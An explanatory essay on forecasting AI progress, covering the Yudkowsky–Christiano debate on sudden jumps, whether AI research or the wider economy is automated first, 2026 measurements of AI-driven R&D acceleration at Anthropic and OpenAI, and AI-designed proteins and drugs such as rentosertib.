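Everyone in the 2021 conversations agreed that technologies start out crude. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used the Wright Flyer, the first powered aeroplane to make a controlled flight, to describe Christiano's view that new things appear as small, poor prototypes and make a big difference only after years of investment. Yudkowsky thought that people at the time could not have got far in predicting the Flyer from trends in travel, because "previous stuff didn't fly" and nobody had built a machine that flew 80% as well.

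Soares pointed out that Yudkowsky and Christiano were placing the Wright Flyer at different points in the history of AI. Yudkowsky thinks the field still lacks some large insights, so the first flight of general intelligence is yet to come, and it doesn't need a precedent. Christiano thinks the first flight was AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. In his view, researchers already have nearly all the fundamental insights they need and are now doing the kind of slow, grinding work that turned the first aeroplanes into airliners.

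Cotra added that progress should be smooth only on measures that many people are trying hard to improve. Many people cared about the cost of travelling a mile, which the Wright Flyer did not reduce, but almost nobody was working on how high a machine could fly. Christiano thought that few people had worked on aeroplanes because the first ones would be of little use.

The Flyer is an awkward example for the threshold view whichever side of this dispute is right. The Wrights first flew in December 1903, the US Army bought an aeroplane from them in 1909, and the first scheduled passenger airline to use aeroplanes opened in Florida in 1914. If general intelligence is still to come but then develops at a similar pace, companies will have years to sell products before it transforms anything. Yudkowsky's argument requires it to become powerful almost as soon as it first works. His reasons for expecting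 this, such as the ease of giving a working AI a hundred times more computing power, are about AI rather than the history of flight.

### A starting probability of 5%

Rohin Shah argued that without detailed knowledge, a forecaster should start from how often technologies in general make sudden jumps. He illustrated this with a random claim about a stranger, that "Alice has a fake skeleton hidden inside her home". You can safely give this a probability of less than 10% without knowing anything about Alice. The probability should rise a little if you learn that she loves Halloween, and a lot if she runs a haunted house every year. For a sudden jump in AI, Shah started at about 5% and saw no detail that should change it much.

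The number is less certain than it sounds, because he only supposed that one technology in twenty had made such a jump. Katja Grace, who also led the survey of AI researchers, and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts made the best-known attempt to examine the history. They searched 38 technological trends for discontinuities, measured each jump by how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate, and counted it as large if it exceeded a hundred years. They found ten events that produced large and robust jumps.

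Grace's team warned readers not to treat 10 in 38 as the base rate for jumps in technology, because they had deliberately looked for trends that might contain discontinuities. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to estimate the rate from technologies chosen without regard to whether they had jumped, and got 24%. Shah replied that the figure for AI should be lower, perhaps as low as 5% if one ignores the chance that the whole model is wrong.

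The gap between 5% and 24% matters a good deal when a forecaster gets new evidence. A 5% chance of a jump means odds of 1 to 19, so to reach an even chance, the forecaster needs evidence that is 19 times as likely in a world with a jump as in one without. Reaching 90% takes evidence that is 171 times as likely. A forecaster who starts at 24% needs evidence just over three times as likely to reach an even chance.

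A jump on one measure can also happen in the middle of a technology's long commercial history, or have very little effect on anything people want. One of the ten jumps was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. It counts as a jump in the speed of crossing because aeroplanes were already much faster than ships by the time one could fly that far. Manufacturers had been selling aeroplanes for about ten years by then. Another of the ten, the Paris Gun of 1918, fired shells to about six times the previous record height but did little for the German war effort.

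### The bomb and the start-ups

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, thought that the history of technology was mostly unhelpful for predicting how powerful the first AGI would be. He imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that new physics would one day make it possible to build bombs that destroy cities, and asked whether that person should expect the first such bomb to ignite the atmosphere too. The sizes of past ships and buildings are almost no help with this question, because the answer depends on how the bomb works. Even a little uncertain physics is more useful than a long list of other inventions. In the same way, he said, the power of the first AGI depends on how general intelligence works.

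Shah would still have said about 5% in 1800, then raised the figure on learning that the bomb used entirely new physics. He wanted to know what corresponds to the new physics in AI. He guessed that AGI would be today's AI scaled up, particularly if it comes soon, and in that case nothing does. Bensinger answered that he was starting from a known example, humans. He compared using the record of all technologies to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

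Ngo was sympathetic, but thought history could also show that people rarely make great leaps of insight and tend to misjudge new technologies. If AGI is possible without a great leap, the rarity of such leaps makes it more likely that people will reach it without one. Bensinger replied that you can't work out the yield of a bomb from either fact.

The bomb supports the threshold view better than the Flyer does, because nobody had made money from a weaker fission product before it. The United States used nuclear weapons in 1945, and the first nuclear power stations to supply public grids opened in the mid-1950s. However, a government at war paid for the bomb and kept it secret, so its makers needed neither customers nor private investors. An AI company that depends on both has strong reasons to sell weaker versions along the way. The bomb would be a much better comparison for a secret state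 project to build AGI.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, had a different worry about Bensinger's reasoning. If he gave a sudden jump more than a 5% chance because it depends on unknown facts about the physical world, he didn't see how to avoid doing the same for countless start-ups that say they are about to revolutionise their industries. Their plans can also sound plausible and depend on unknown physical facts. He mentioned the investor Peter Thiel, who had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology. As far as Karnofsky knew, none of them had come close to achieving those plans, though some had made money from something far less exciting.

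Unlike most start-ups, AI has a working example in the human brain. That is a good reason to expect AGI to be possible and eventually powerful, and Karnofsky agreed that AI might take over the world. It is a much weaker reason to expect the *first* version to be powerful, which is what the two sides disagree about. Bensinger himself said that he wouldn't be confused by someone who gave Yudkowsky's view a 25% probability. He objected to people who got down to about 5% just by arguing that AI research is a fairly efficient market.

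### What this does to the two bounds

Anyone who takes Shah's approach has to mix the two views, and the invented figures for Oskar and Ines show what happens. Suppose his probabilities are right if progress is gradual and hers are right if there is a sudden jump. He gave 95% to the service that solves open mathematical problems, and she gave 60%. With a 5% chance of a jump, the mixture is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 93%,

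so the service still counts as a confident yes. With Sempere's 24%, it comes to about 87% and no longer does. The tipping point is a chance of about 14%. The Alzheimer's drug drops out even at 5%, because Oskar was only just confident of it to begin with.

The upper bound hardly moves as the chance of a jump rises. The atomic factory stays below 10% whatever that chance is, and the therapy that adds ten healthy years can be confidently ruled out only if a jump is certain. So a gradualist who admits a modest chance of being wrong loses some confidence about what will come first, but gains almost no new reason to rule technologies out. Someone who reasons like Bensinger can't get either bound from the history of technology, and has to base the argument for each product on what it takes to design it.

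Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave probabilities for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and neither was close to confident. Christiano gave one chance in three that AI would prove it before world economic growth reached a sustained 7% a year, a point he thought was relatively close to the end. Yudkowsky gave about 65% for a proof before the world ends if AGI is fairly far off, and 40% if it comes within five years. He thought a proof should be easier than AGI, but that faster progress would make it less likely that anyone works on this particular problem in time. Christiano's argument from investment barely applies here either, because hardly anybody would pay for the proof.

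## Whether AI research or the wider economy is automated first

AI companies spend heavily on research that makes AI better. If AI learns to do this research before it can do most other jobs, it could improve very fast while shops and hospitals still look much as they do today. If AI research is among the last jobs it learns, people will already have been buying robots and AI-designed medicines for years. Since 2025, the debate has mostly been between people who expect AI research to be automated first, those who expect broad automation to come first, and those who expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did.

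### AI research first

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI research is automated before the wider economy. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI agents mainly to improve AI. By March 2027 the agents can do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each running at 30 times human speed. But OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because the agents have to wait for experiments. Better agents raise this to fifty times by September, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of the year.

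"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which a company called OpenBrain starts selling a cheap version of its agent in July 2027. Many new apps are released, studios make polished video games in a month, and a tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend. These AI friends are similar to Yudkowsky's anime companions. Large numbers of new robots come only in 2028, after superintelligence. The nine months between automated programmers and superintelligence are long enough to write and sell software, but not to develop much else.

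In its December 2025 model, the team behind the scenario put full automation of coding about three years later than it had before, mainly because it now expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026 the team moved its estimate part of the way back towards the earlier date.

Tom Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, has studied the same mechanism, which he calls a "software intelligence explosion". In 2025 he and Tom Houlden estimated a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

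### When progress can feed itself

Suppose researchers take twelve months to double the efficiency of their algorithms, so that the same AI needs half as much computing power. The next doubling takes three times as much work because they have used up some of the easier ideas, but they also have better AI to help them. If that AI lets the same people and chips do three times as much work per month, the next doubling takes twelve months again. If they do only twice as much, it takes eighteen months, and progress slows.

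If they do four times as much, it takes nine months. If each later doubling also takes three quarters as long as the one before, the total time is 12 + 9 + 6.75 + … = 48 months. In theory, this means infinitely many doublings within four years, though in practice something like a physical limit on efficiency would stop the doublings first.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds people or chips. In its simplest form, their condition is

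(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI ability) > 1.

Each term is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research, for example, is the percentage by which efficiency rises in the long run when research effort rises by 1%. In industries from farming to semiconductors, new ideas get harder to find so quickly that steady progress takes more and more researchers. AI research might be an exception because AI can do some of the researchers' work.

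Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run on the same chips. Progress then accelerates by itself if the return to research is above 1 and more researchers are all that's needed. Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1, since efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. That is close to the threshold, so whether progress accelerates depends heavily on other details.

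The most important constraint is computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises research effort by only 41%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. However, better AI researchers might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. One attempt to measure how far labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

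Progress could also speed up and then stall. Suppose that training an AI has two stages that cost the same, and that AI researchers can greatly improve only one of them. Even if they made that stage free, the total cost would only halve.

### Broad automation first

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu left the research group Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu said that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. He and Erdil expect explosive economic growth to come from AI doing all kinds of work across the economy.

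Erdil and Matthew Barnett, another founder of Mechanize, had argued in an essay for Epoch that research contributes less to growth than people tend to think, and that it takes so many different skills that an AI able to do all of it could do most other jobs too. Yudkowsky says something very similar about inventing nanotechnology, but concludes that little of consequence will come first. Erdil and his colleagues conclude the opposite, because they expect AI to gain the skills one at a time over decades, and companies can sell products based on each.

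Their forecast depends on how many skills AI still lacks and how much more computing power developers can add. Besiroglu estimated that training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, and that AI had gained a major ability for roughly every three. He suggested that AI might still need to learn to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently, and make full use of images and sound. But he thought compute might grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before it took up a sizeable share of world output, which at the old rate would add about one more major ability.

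Erdil guessed that an AI able to do every remote job would arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu's guess was about 20% sooner. Twenty years is enough time to develop a drug or a household robot, and sometimes a successor as well.

Erdil also thinks people underestimate how varied jobs are. He expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but pointed out that travel agents spend only a small part of their time on bookings. This is a good argument against sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker one against AI automating AI research, which may need far fewer skills than the whole economy. For example, Erdil complained that he couldn't ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to pick up a cup, but improving a training algorithm doesn't require that ability.

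Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could finish a newly released video game that had no guides online. He would also change his mind substantially if OpenAI's revenue reached $500 billion, but not if it reached only $100 billion.

### Adoption over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that either kind of explosion is coming. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new methods from product development, adoption by users, and the changes organisations must make to benefit. The later steps take time even when invention is quick, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They count even technologies as important as electricity as "normal", and electric motors did little for factories until owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about forty years.

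In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Ajeya Cotra described why many people find slow change more plausible. Radio, television, computers and the internet all arrived without a visible jump in economic growth, and large projects nearly always hit unexpected obstacles. Cotra herself expected AI to outdo the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. She thought uncontrollably powerful AI might follow automated AI research within a year.

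If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, very many products will be commercialised before transformative AI, because slow adoption delays the transformation without stopping companies from making their first sales. There may also be no clear point at which AI becomes transformative. Nobody can name the year electricity transformed the world, so someone judging a bet about what people could buy before then would have to choose a date.

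AI companies can adopt AI much faster than hospitals or factories can. If they use it to make much better AI, slow adoption elsewhere may not matter. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. In November 2025, they and several people who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint essay agreeing that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if companies deployed it soon. The two groups still disagree about how soon anyone could build one.

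None of these authors has ranked the six products that Ines and Oskar ranked, but their arguments suggest roughly these answers to whether each would be on sale before transformative AI:

| Product | AI research first | Broad automation first | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that solves open mathematical problems to order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Home robot that empties any dishwasher | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
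| Car that drives itself on any road in any weather | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| AI-designed drug that halts Alzheimer's disease | Only if trials are already well advanced | Yes | Yes |
| Therapy that adds ten healthy years of life | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Desktop factory that assembles goods atom by atom | No | Doubtful | Perhaps, if it is possible at all |

The second and third columns are nearly the same, although the forecasters behind them disagree about almost everything that happens afterwards. Telling the two columns apart requires asking how widely people use these products. Research-first forecasters give different answers about what is on sale, and their view is the easiest to check early because the process they describe would start inside a few companies.

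### What the companies measured in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude's choices of the next research step with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made it 64% of the time.

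Lines of code are a poor measure of research. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate what the eightfold rise implies for researchers' productivity, and his colleagues disagreed about the answer. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI speeds up only the coding, her output can at most double. One reader of Kwa's analysis wrote that AI made testing product ideas faster and cheaper, but good ideas turned up about as often as before.

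OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, looked at whole tasks instead. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI said that people were still central to its research.

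OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model in 2026 estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. They were using different AI at a different company, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

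There are other reasons to distrust what staff say about their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. In May 2026, a METR review found that an Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how the questions were framed.

METR has also tested agents on research directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reported that people had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, with each recent 1% gain in speed taking roughly $2,500 of human work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. At the human rate, $10,000 would have produced a gain of about 4%, but the agents made only small improvements.

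*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to an apple-picking robot that can only reach the low branches. The robot can save a lot of labour at first, but then people have to pick the rest. Progress comes in spurts if each new model is only a slightly taller robot, but it can keep accelerating if the robots grow faster than the apples get scarce.

### Twice as fast, but perhaps not self-sustaining

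In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. In a paper released by July and updated in September, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether progress in AI research was sustaining itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the index. Efficiency has tripled as research effort has tripled, so for progress to sustain itself, a seven-point gain must roughly triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

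Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had improved by 16 points over the same period. Productivity that grows by 9% per point quadruples after 16 points. The researchers thought the reported gain was probably too high, which would make the true figure lower than 9%. But 9% is an average since early 2025, when AI may not have helped programmers at all, so the latest models may add more per point. In a July note on the paper for METR (2026), two of the researchers called the estimate "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

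On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its researchers had spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing Anthropic staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no sign of a serious bottleneck ahead.

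This is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research substantially, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of the conclusions and said that publishing the details would help others go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

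Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She now works at METR but did not work on the assessment. A best estimate of 1.9 times is slightly under two, so she has a stronger case that Anthropic expects this rate than that it has observed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research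 group says*.

Cotra argues that for AI progress to double, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. If training compute and better algorithms each used to provide half of the growth in AI ability, doubling the total through algorithms alone means improving them three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, tripling that speed takes nine times the labour. Under a range of assumptions, Cotra gets four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner.

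Her figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The staff's figure has the usual problems of self-reports, and hers depends heavily on how much experiments matter relative to labour. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, tripling the pace would take only about five times the labour.

The pace of progress can double without being self-sustaining, because companies keep increasing their inputs. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If something similar happened at Anthropic, part of the acceleration may come from a surge in spending on agents. Such growth cannot continue for long, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

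The newest figures could also be consistent with a self-reinforcing process. Anthropic's staff reported about twice the productivity gain from its best internal model as they had from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If both surveys are accurate, and research effort doubled too, the 15% condition holds as long as the new model is less than about five points better than Mythos 5. If people's work counts for only half of research effort, the limit is two and a half points. A fairly small error in either survey could change whether the condition holds.

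Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's result several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He says that a naive extrapolation leads, in less than a year, to AI that fully automates its own improvement. Cotra's extrapolation, which she also calls naive, gives superintelligence in the same time. It assumes that the gains will keep compounding, but one year of doubled progress can't establish that.

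### Whether faster research reaches the shops

METR's estimate is about "well specified tasks". Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities are enough for AI research to speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues think such an acceleration would be most likely in software, games, mathematics and other fields where a computer can quickly check the answer. It might also lead to new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields lag behind.

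Narrow progress would help the mathematics service in Ines and Oskar's table straight away, but would do much less for the dishwasher robot. It might not bring transformative AI any closer. The robot and the drug would then have as much time to reach the market as before, and Erdil and Besiroglu could be right about the order of products even though they doubted the acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues also describe how narrow progress could spread. An AI used only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, and then robots could learn quickly too.

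## AI design in biology and medicine

A computer can't check a biology experiment the way it checks a proof, but AI has gone further in protein design than in most other kinds of physical engineering. Laboratories have tested thousands of AI-designed proteins, and a drug with an AI-generated molecule is now in the last stage of human trials.

### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading a protein's amino acid sequence is cheap, but measuring its shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed, predicts the shape from the sequence. In a blind test in 2020, most of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

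AlphaFold 2 first looks up similar protein sequences from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often requires a matching change at the other. A neural network uses many such clues to predict the position of every atom, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. It learned from roughly 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to this narrow, specialised data. Two of AlphaFold 2's makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

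Biologists also use predicted shapes to search for natural proteins. Evolution often preserves a protein's shape long after its sequence has changed beyond recognition, so a search by shape can find relatives that a search by sequence misses. The Innovative Genomics Institute reports that Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, used AlphaFold 2 in this way with her colleagues. It helped them find unknown natural enzymes faster, rather than design new ones.

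### From shape to sequence

A designer has the opposite problem of finding a sequence that will produce the shape or function she wants. She can't try every possible sequence, since even a short chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, of them.

Designers usually start with an AI model that proposes a backbone, the rough path of the protein chain. RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, starts with random positions and gradually removes the noise until they form a plausible protein. A second model proposes sequences that should fold into this backbone. A folding model such as AlphaFold then predicts the shape of each sequence, and the designers make and test only the best of those that match the backbone.

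The folding model saves a lot of money because it filters out most bad designs before anyone pays for an experiment. Yudkowsky objected to Ngo that a second system of this kind would need the same examples as the first, but for proteins, laboratories had already spent fifty years collecting those examples.

### How many designs work

The simplest function to design is binding, in which one protein sticks to another. Many medicines work by binding to a protein in the body and blocking it. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a large test in which two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed small binding proteins for 15 targets. Anthropic gave them a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, a collection of papers, and the specialist design and folding models that the field already uses. Its staff then mostly approved requests and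 kept the computers running. Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran the specialist models and decided which designs to submit.

Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 (27%) bound their targets. Claude succeeded at least once for 14 of the 15 targets. When the models worked on all the targets at once, 23% of Opus 4.8's designs and 27% of Mythos Preview's succeeded. Mythos Preview's success rate was 35% when it worked on one target at a time.

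Anthropic says that 10 to 15% of designs typically work today, but that figure comes from a public database of designs for many different targets. RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, allows a fairer comparison because people had recently competed to design binders for it. About 40% of Mythos Preview's RBX1 designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the competitors'. But Anthropic asked for only 30 designs per target in each run, so 40% is about a dozen proteins.

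Success rates also ranged from 0% to 90% between targets. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein clearly bound. At the average success rate of 27%, the chance of 90 failures in a row would be less than one in a trillion, so this target must be much harder than the others. Anthropic attributes this to the protein's smooth surface, which leaves a binder little to grip. Claude also found only three binders, none of them strong, for a target that does not exist in nature. By Ngo and Yudkowsky's test of depth, a shallow system should fail on an unfamiliar target like this. Claude did badly but did not fail completely.

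Antibodies are harder to design because they bind their targets with flexible loops, but they are much more useful, since many existing drugs are antibodies. In 2025 the start-up Chai Discovery reported that 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model bound their targets, which it said was more than a hundred times the success rate of earlier computational methods. The company tested at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one binder for half of the targets.

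Enzymes are harder still to design, because an enzyme has to hold another molecule in exactly the right position and then change it, often in several steps. In 2025 Baker's laboratory designed enzymes that split a common type of chemical bond, starting from little more than the arrangement of the few atoms that carry out the reaction. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes a new enzyme from Doudna's team that can bind to DNA and cut it. It belongs to a natural family, the probable ancestors of the CRISPR enzymes, but no organism is known to make it. These results show that enzymes can be designed, but we can't tell from a few successes how often the methods work.

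To be useful as a drug, a working binder also has to reach the right tissue, last long enough to work and do little harm elsewhere. Anthropic says that binding is only the first step, and that small proteins of this kind are not a standard type of drug.

In a second experiment, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 analyse one chemical sample using raw instrument files from a contract laboratory. Opus 5 finished in 23 minutes and measured the sample's purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory took four days to deliver its report, but a chemist usually needs only half an hour to an hour for this analysis, and the sample spends much of the remaining time in a queue. AI can therefore save a chemist some work without bringing a drug to market much sooner.

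### The enzyme system that Claude found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 to examine further. One agent noticed an odd pattern of repeated DNA beside one of these genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a natural system that people later turned into a tool. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and nobody yet knows what the new system does.

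A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that his own unpublished research contained "essentially the same finding". Mestre had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, for which he used Claude extensively. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he had shared his analyses and drafts of his dissertation through his private Claude account. He does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He thinks that either information about it reached Claude in training, or people brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than "autonomous discovery" suggests, and he finds the second more plausible. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

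If Claude had learned of the system in training, finding it again would be little evidence that it can do research. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the preprint on the discovery by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence that Claude had not. Records of the agents' work show that Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats, and Yoon and colleagues traced the recognition to signals inside the model Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. But all six authors work at Anthropic, and a model that had picked up a hint in training might still examine the DNA in the same way.

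The evidence is even less useful for testing Mestre's second explanation, because records of what the agents did can't show how much people already knew when they chose where to search. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks AI excels at the "needle in a haystack search" rather than the "imaginative breakthrough". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. If several groups were getting close to the same discovery, it probably didn't require an unusually deep idea.

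### Drugs and the label "AI-discovered"

AI can help develop a drug by choosing its target (the part of the body's machinery that the drug acts on), designing the molecule, or predicting how the molecule will behave. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that there is no agreed standard for how much of this work AI must do for a drug to count as "AI-discovered". As of the tracker's last check on 18 November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved a drug that met any of the usual definitions.

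The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In June 2026 the pill beat Sotyktu, an approved rival, in a phase 3 trial, the large kind that usually comes before approval. BioWorld's *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* explains that both drugs act on the same protein. Sotyktu has been on sale since 2022, so the target did not come from AI. AI helped only with finding the molecule, and Nimbus, the American company that discovered it, also used physics-based simulation for that step.

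Older software raises the same difficulty. In 2022 South Korea approved a vaccine built on a protein that Baker's institute had designed by computer, but mostly with physics-based methods. The question of when the first "AI-designed medicine" goes on sale could therefore have three different answers, depending on the definition.

### Rentosertib

AI did much more of the design of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used one AI system to choose a protein called TNIK as the target and another to generate a molecule that blocks it. The company took about 18 months to go from starting its search for a target to having a molecule ready for preclinical testing, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico then tested the drug's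 safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes the first trial in patients, which took place in China. The investigators randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, but the investigators also measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a full breath, an amount that usually falls as the disease gets worse.

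Among the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day, the average rose by 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). Among the 17 on the placebo, it fell by 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, with a 95% interval of about −10 to 245 ml by a rough calculation from these two intervals, so the trial does not quite rule out that the drug had no effect. The evidence is slightly weaker still because this was the best of three doses. Seven of the 18 patients on this dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo. Results on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

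The phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is how quickly they lose lung capacity. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September and calls this the first phase 3 trial of a drug made with generative AI. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial "under favorable conditions", which means 2029 or 2030.

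Insilico says in *AI Meets IPF* that it now takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a molecule for trials, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. If so, it saves 17 to 35 months. That is a large saving on one step, but even 35 months is shorter than the time rentosertib still needs.

### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

Jayatunga and colleagues made an early attempt at a count in 2024, using trials that had finished by the end of 2023. The table compares their results with historical rates from the FDA, which are a rough guide for the public, and from a trade body's count for 2011 to 2020.

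| Phase | FDA guide | Industry, 2011–2020 | AI-discovered drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: is it safe, and at what dose? | About 70% | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| 2: does it seem to work? | About 33% | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 3: does it work in a large trial? | 25–30% | 58% | None through by mid-2025 |

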